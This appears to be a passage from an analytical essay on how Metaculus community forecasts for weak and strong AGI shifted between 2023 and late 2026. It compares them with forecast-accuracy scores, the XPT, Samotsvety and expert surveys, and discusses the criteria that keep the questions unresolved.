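The January 2024 reading of 2031 or later is more useful because it shows that neither trend continued into the winter. The median was October 2031 in mid-April. If it had fallen by 5.5 years per year, it would have reached the middle of 2027 by January. At 16 years per year, it would have reached 2019, which had already passed. The simplest explanation is that the strong question's median stayed roughly where it was, though it could also have dropped to 2030 in June and recovered by Christmas. "Settled" therefore fits the strong question better than "kept shortening", but there is little data from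 the quarter itself. The weak question has no later reading for comparison.

### Whether a warning should move a date

No known Metaculus comments from these weeks explain why forecasters changed or kept their AGI forecasts. The closest evidence is what people wrote about the same events elsewhere, and they mostly argued about the dangers of AI.

One dispute was over whose opinion should count. In an exchange that Mowshowitz reproduced around 11 May, the computer scientist Pedro Domingos pointed out that most AI researchers thought the idea of AI ending civilisation was "baloney". Hinton answered that most people had once thought the earth was flat. Melanie Mitchell, another computer scientist, suggested asking cognitive scientists when machines would become smarter than people, since they actually knew something about human intelligence, and Hinton replied that he was a cognitive scientist.

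Deferring to experts on dates could easily have pushed the Metaculus forecast later. In AI Impacts' 2022 survey, machine learning researchers gave a 50% chance that AI would outperform people at every task by 2059. In the next survey, in autumn 2023, that date was 2047. The warnings may have contributed to this large revision, but so may ChatGPT, GPT-4 and other events between the surveys. The revised date was still some 15 years later than the Metaculus median for strong AGI, partly because the survey's definition was much harder to meet. Even so, a forecaster deferring to the profession as a whole, rather than to its most famous member, had no grounds for predicting a date before 2031.

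The economist Tyler Cowen said that Hinton's concerns had not meaningfully changed his view of AI risk. Mowshowitz described Cowen as expecting the future to resemble the past and thinking of AI mainly as a problem for economists. Forecasters had a stronger case for leaving their AGI dates unchanged than Cowen had for not worrying, because Hinton's arguments about risk were new to many people, while his evidence about timing was PaLM, a model from 2022. LessWrong readers had already argued in March about whether GPT-4 should have surprised anyone who was paying attention, and such people had even less reason to be surprised by PaLM.

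Regulation was the only subject in these weeks that might have given forecasters a reason to move their dates later. Early in May the White House called in the heads of the leading AI companies and announced $140 million for research and public evaluations of the companies' models. One poster, Anton, reacted with "it's never been more over". Mowshowitz found it strange that people who wanted faster AI already thought they had lost, given how little the government had done. By contrast, the columnist Megan McArdle argued in the Washington Post that a race to AGI was inevitable, whatever anyone called for. None of the three estimated how many years regulation might delay AGI.

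Altman's plan could have delayed AGI if Congress had adopted it, but its effect on the Metaculus dates would have depended on which part Congress chose. Both questions count the first public description of a system and its abilities. A company that had to pass safety tests before releasing a model could still announce what the model could do, and the question could resolve during the tests. A licence requirement for large training runs would be a more serious obstacle, because without the training there would be nothing to announce. Metaculus users now list strong US regulation among the key factors on *When will the first general AI system be devised*, but the only dated item on that list is from November 2026, so the list is not evidence of what they thought in 2023.

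Fear of extinction can also distort a forecast without changing anyone's beliefs about when AGI will arrive. AI Impacts noted that prediction markets cannot reward a correct prediction if the predicted event prevents the payout. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 50% chance by 2031, and thinks it would kill everyone with a probability of 30% if it came by then and 10% if it came later. The forecaster then sees an 80% chance that people survive to score the forecast, including a 35% chance that they survive and AGI arrives by 2031. Since 35 is 44% of 80, the forecaster would maximise the expected score by entering 44% instead of 50%, which pushes the median later. The effect would vanish if early and late AGI seemed equally deadly. Metaculus users compete for reputation, not money, so few of them probably made this calculation, but a public that had just become more frightened of early AGI would,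 if anything, have had a slightly stronger incentive to forecast a later date.

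## What the forecasts were worth, then and since

Nobody could score the AGI forecasts in the spring of 2023, because both questions were still open. But Metaculus had more than a hundred AI questions with known answers, and people argued that spring about how well its users had forecast them.

### Better than a coin flip

The forecaster Vasco Grilo downloaded the site's results on 13 March. On yes-or-no questions about AI, the community prediction had a Brier score of 0.237, averaged over the time each question was open. Forecasting 50% every time would score 0.25, so Grilo concluded that these forecasts were close to random. The score across all subjects was 0.126.

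It is also easy to do better than a coin flip. About 36.5% of the AI questions in Grilo's sample resolved Yes, and someone who knew this and entered 36.5% every time would have scored 0.232 (0.365 × 0.635), slightly better than the crowd. The Metaculus Prediction, which gave more weight to forecasters with good records, did much better at 0.168. Some forecasters evidently had useful information, much of which was lost in the plain median.

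Metaculus (2023) replied on 30 May, the day of the extinction statement. Its staff objected that Grilo's figure covered only a small subset of the AI questions. Metaculus counted 152 resolved ones, of which 64 were yes-or-no questions and 88 asked for a date or a quantity:

| Forecast | 64 yes-or-no questions (Brier score) | 88 date or quantity questions (CRPS) |
|---|---|---|
| Community prediction | 0.207 | 0.096 |
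| Metaculus Prediction | 0.182 | 0.103 |
| Forecast with no information | 0.25 | 0.172 |

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) treats a date question as a series of yes-or-no questions (will it happen by 2027, by 2028, and so on) and averages their Brier scores, so lower is again better. If a forecast names one exact date, its CRPS is the size of its miss as a share of the question's range. On a question with an evenly spaced range of a hundred years, a score of 0.096 is therefore as good as naming a single date and missing by almost ten years.

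Metaculus's staff also argued that 0.207 was a respectable score on hard questions. If an event has probability p, even a perfect forecaster expects a Brier score of p(1 − p), which is worse than 0.207 when p is between about 30% and 70%. In a simulation that assumed the community prediction was perfectly calibrated, it scored worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time. This is a good defence of the forecasters' calibration but a weaker one of their usefulness, since a forecast of 50% can be perfectly calibrated and still uninformative. The score of 0.207 is about 11% better than the 0.232 from Grilo's base rate. The result for dates and quantities is stronger, because an uninformed forecast had less than a 0.1% chance of scoring that well by luck.

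Alexander had reported a better result in April. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 4/24/23* (2023) cited another analysis by Grilo, which gave the AI forecasts a score of 0.160, against 0.248 for a simple guess from past frequencies. The 0.160 score is so close to 0.168 that it probably describes the Metaculus Prediction. In June Alexander wrote that forecasts improved on such guesses only about half as much for AI as for other subjects, but his figures of 0.88 for AI and 1.25 for other subjects make the improvement about 70% as large.

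Almost none of this evidence concerned distant events. Grilo found only eight resolved questions on Metaculus with a forecast from five years before the outcome. Metaculus's staff warned that a good record on AI questions in general did not guarantee accuracy on any particular one. One staff member added that the community's worst misses on dates and quantities came from overconfidence.

### Benchmarks came early and other things came late

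Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk, commissioned a Metaculus tournament on AI progress with cash prizes. By June 2023, 69 of its 111 questions had clear answers. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, July 2023) found no overall bias in either direction across those 69 questions. But forecasters had underestimated scores on AI benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. They had perhaps slightly overestimated economic measures too.

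Prieto doubted that all of these were good measures of AI progress. One computing question was about the world's top supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations, and the number of papers in any half-year depends on conference deadlines. The forecasts' accuracy was also poor. Their average logarithmic score was 0.701, compared with 2.17 for all such questions on the site. Higher scores are better, and zero is the score for spreading the probability evenly. About 70% of the forecasts scored above zero.

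Two more benchmark forecasts came due on 30 June 2023, for the best scores on MMLU and on MATH, a set of competition problems. Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, had published his own forecasts the previous July and now compared them with other people's. The record on MATH had reached 69.6%, a little below his median, and GPT-4's record on MMLU was somewhat above his median for that test. He thought Metaculus had done slightly better than he had. GPT-4's MMLU result was far outside the range that forecasters on the rival platform Hypermind had considered likely.

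Steinhardt also ranked Metaculus above the participants in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). There, subject experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent records on mostly political questions, made forecasts and tried to persuade one another. This comparison is partly circular, because the XPT forecasts were for 2024 and he had to judge them by what Metaculus users expected in August 2023.

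The AGI questions mix the two kinds of progress that Prieto separated. If forecasters kept underestimating progress on benchmarks, AI would meet the exam-like conditions sooner than they expected. Assembling a model car and organising a long Turing test are not benchmarks in that sense, and these studies don't show whether forecasters would expect them too early or too late.

### Alexander on the swings

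Alexander's June essay dealt with the AGI dates themselves. By his account, the forecast date for weak AGI started at 2055, dropped to 2033 after GPT-3 came out in 2020, climbed again, and fell steeply around April 2022. It changed little after that, even when ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out. He did not give the exact forecast as of June 2023.

The last part is hard to reconcile with the dated readings. Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* gives the Metaculus medians for 31 October 2022 as 2028 for weak AGI and 2040 for strong AGI. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November and GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. By 24 March, the weak date was about mid-2025 and the strong date about 2033, roughly three and seven years earlier than they had been less than five months before. The seven-year shift is less certain, because Alexander remembered both 2022 dates as late 2020s or early 2030s.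 Much of the movement may also have come in November, before ChatGPT's release.

Alexander may have been looking at a plot that went up to 2055, where a drop of three years looks negligible. But the remaining wait shrank by roughly 70% in 2022, from about 20 years to under six, and by roughly 60% over the winter, from under six years to a little over two. His description fits the weeks after GPT-4 better, when the forecast date for weak AGI seems to have stayed the same or moved slightly later.

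His larger complaint was that such swings discredit the forecast. Users had taken 20 years off the weak date after GPT-3, put 15 back "for approximately no reason", and then gone lower than ever because of papers that confirmed what people already half believed. If the current estimate was right, he wrote, the one from three years earlier had been 25 years off. (His conclusion puts the shift over three years at 15 years, perhaps because he was counting from a different starting point.)

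The forecasters he quoted were all explaining or criticising the 2022 drop in the forecast date, not reacting to the events of spring 2023. One, TryingToPredictFuture, thought Google's PaLM paper showed that the company could now turn money into better models almost automatically. Another said the results had been predictable but still removed uncertainty. TemetNosce, one of the site's top 100 forecasters, thought the earlier dates had been wildly out of line with progress in the field. Daniel Kokotajlo of OpenAI said that people often change their forecasts around a big event because it makes them sit down and think, whether or not the event taught them much.

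A small change of mind can move a median a long way. Suppose a forecaster gives a 45% chance that scaling up existing methods will produce AGI around 2030, and a 55% chance that it will take until around 2060. The median is then about 2060. If the forecaster moves ten percentage points from the later date to the earlier one after reading a paper like PaLM's, the median falls to about 2030. The 2022 fall could have been a reasonable response like this. The 15 years that forecasters added beforehand are harder to justify, because Alexander found no news that would explain them.

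Some statistical evidence supports distrusting forecasts that move a lot. Prieto summarised Grilo's finding that forecasts on AI questions were less accurate when forecasters made more updates and when those updates carried less information. The sample was small, though, and a hard question could easily cause both the updates and the errors.

Alexander still thought the forecasts were better than nothing. He settled on 10 to 40 years, or 2033 to 2063, for AI able to do anything humans can. That spring, Metaculus users forecast strong AGI for October 2031, and on a related question they expected another one to five years before AI could beat people at everything, which put them at the early edge of his range.

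### Other forecasters were later

The XPT had included a question much like the two on Metaculus. To qualify, an AI had to pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, answer questions across many fields, solve the APPS programming problems and learn Montezuma's Revenge, but it did not have to build anything. Hadshar judged this harder than the weak Metaculus question and easier than the strong one. The equivalent Metaculus forecast in October 2022 would therefore have been between 2028 and 2040, while the XPT superforecasters predicted 2060.

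| Forecasters | Date of forecast | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, weak question | 31 October 2022 | 2028 |
| Metaculus, strong question | 31 October 2022 | 2040 |
| XPT experts | 31 October 2022 | 2046 |
| XPT superforecasters | 31 October 2022 | 2060 |
| Samotsvety | 21 January 2023 | 2041 |

Samotsvety is a group of forecasters with an exceptional record, mostly on questions about politics and technology that resolve within a year. Samotsvety (2023) defined AGI by an adversarial Turing test in which the machine competes against a person in the top 5% of the population in general knowledge, with experts on call. Eight members gave an average probability of 31% by 2030 and 63% by 2050. Their individual medians ranged from 2034 to 2060, even after weeks of discussion. Their forecasts had recently moved earlier, partly because they had spent more time using the latest systems.

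Some XPT participants thought that Metaculus was biased towards early dates for AI. Their own answers were not very stable either. In a survey after the tournament, superforecasters gave a 13% chance of AGI by 2070, defined as cheap AI that could fully replace human labour or change the economy as much. This harder definition explains some of the difference from a median of 2060, but Hadshar also found that superforecasters gave later dates when asked about AGI directly.

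The forecasters who gave later dates for AGI than Metaculus have since moved closer to its forecast. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), superforecasters surveyed in April and May 2026 gave a median of 2047, assuming that AGI arrives before 2100, and experts gave 2050. The survey defined AGI as able to do nearly all non-physical work at the level of a strong professional, so these figures are not directly comparable with those from 2022.

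On shorter-term questions, forecasters have recently been too cautious. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most. AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 did not expect AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, until about 2054. It apparently solved one of those in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

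### Both dates up to December 2026

The readings after 2023 come from dated copies of Metaculus's pages, mainly the page for the weak question, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020). Ranges in brackets are interquartile.

| Date of reading | Weak median | Strong median | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 December 2024 | no reading | 1 January 2032 (July 2027 to April 2043) | Metaculus |
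| 28 January 2025 | 11 December 2026 (September 2025 to October 2029) | no reading | Metaculus |
| 18 July 2025 | 2 May 2027 (December 2025 to May 2030) | no reading | Metaculus |
| 31 August 2025 | 19 April 2027 (January 2026 to June 2030) | no reading | Metaculus |
| 30 October 2025 | 17 October 2027 | June 2033 (October 2028 to June 2045) | Anthony |
| 20 June 2026 | 23 June 2028 (November 2026 to March 2032) | February 2033 (March 2029 to June 2041) | Metaculus |
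| Between July and October 2026 | 3 September 2027 (September 2026 to November 2029) | 8 November 2030 (March 2028 to October 2036) | Metaculus |
| 6 December 2026 | no reading | 15 April 2030 | Metaculus |

From March 2023 to June 2026, the forecast date on the weak question kept moving later. It was a little over two years away in March 2023, 1.9 years away in January 2025, and 2.0 years away in both October 2025 and June 2026. Alexander's essay mentions Platt's Law, the observation that forecasts of advanced AI always put it about 30 years in the future. Forecasts on the weak question followed much the same pattern, but at about two years.

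The strong date moved only three months between the spring of 2023 and December 2024, from October 2031 to January 2032. It then slipped by almost a year and a half during 2025. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, noted that several well-known forecasters also adopted later dates that year, but that everyone in its comparison who updated between January and April 2026 chose an earlier one. But in June 2026 the strong date on Metaculus was only about four months earlier than it had been the previous October, and the weak date was eight months later.

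Then the date on the strong question moved earlier by two years and ten months in under half a year. No known comments explain the change. New participants may account for much of it, since the number of forecasters on the weak question rose from about 1,700 to about 1,800 between the June reading and the next one. If a hundred people joined and the site still used its 2023 weights, the newest hundred forecasts would make up about 70% of the total weight.

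In 2023, The Decoder reported a median forecast of January 2026 for weak AGI. That date has passed without the question resolving, but this is little evidence against the forecast, because an accurate median date should pass without the event half the time. The 2023 forecast for weak AGI was about 20 months earlier than the latest median, and the forecast for strong AGI was about 18 months later than its latest median.

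### What keeps the questions open

Mathematics and programming are unlikely to be the obstacle. Todd reports that by September 2026 AI had scored 94% on FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems, while the weak question requires a good SAT score. On LiveCodeBench Pro, which uses competition problems harder than typical interview questions, AI had reached 53% by the end of 2025, far above what forecasters expected. No recent results are known for some of the exact tests in the criteria, namely Winogrande, first attempts at the APPS problems, and the weakest subject on MMLU, probably because such old tests no longer distinguish between the best models. The limit on SAT exams in the training data could still be an obstacle.

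The Turing tests require somebody to recruit expert judges and human competitors, and no known event has met the terms of either question. Samotsvety warned in 2023 that judges might still be able to unmask an AI long after it had become very capable and valuable. No single general system is known to have explored all of Montezuma's Revenge within the time limit.

The strong AGI question also requires the AI to assemble a model car. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of expert forecasts by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, says the robotics requirement makes the definition too strict, because an AI could do remote work or help with research long before it could assemble things. The review also calls the definition too loose, because it does not require long independent projects or new scientific ideas.

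Developers could get the question resolved without running the tests, by credibly stating that their system meets the criteria. They have little reason to do so. In October 2025 Metaculus users gave a 1% chance that a major laboratory would claim by the end of the year to have developed AGI. In 2022 TemetNosce had worried less about whether an AI could pass the tests within a decade than about whether anybody would run them or make the statement.

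The median forecasts suggest that the strong question measures something other than raw ability. In October 2025, the median date for strong AGI was about 68 months after the one for weak AGI, but Metaculus users expected superintelligence only 33 months after weak AGI. By the reading from the second half of 2026, the gaps were 38 and 28 months. Subtracting medians is a rough method, but taken at face value, these forecasts have superintelligence arriving before any AI meets the strong question's criteria, which include assembling a model Ferrari.
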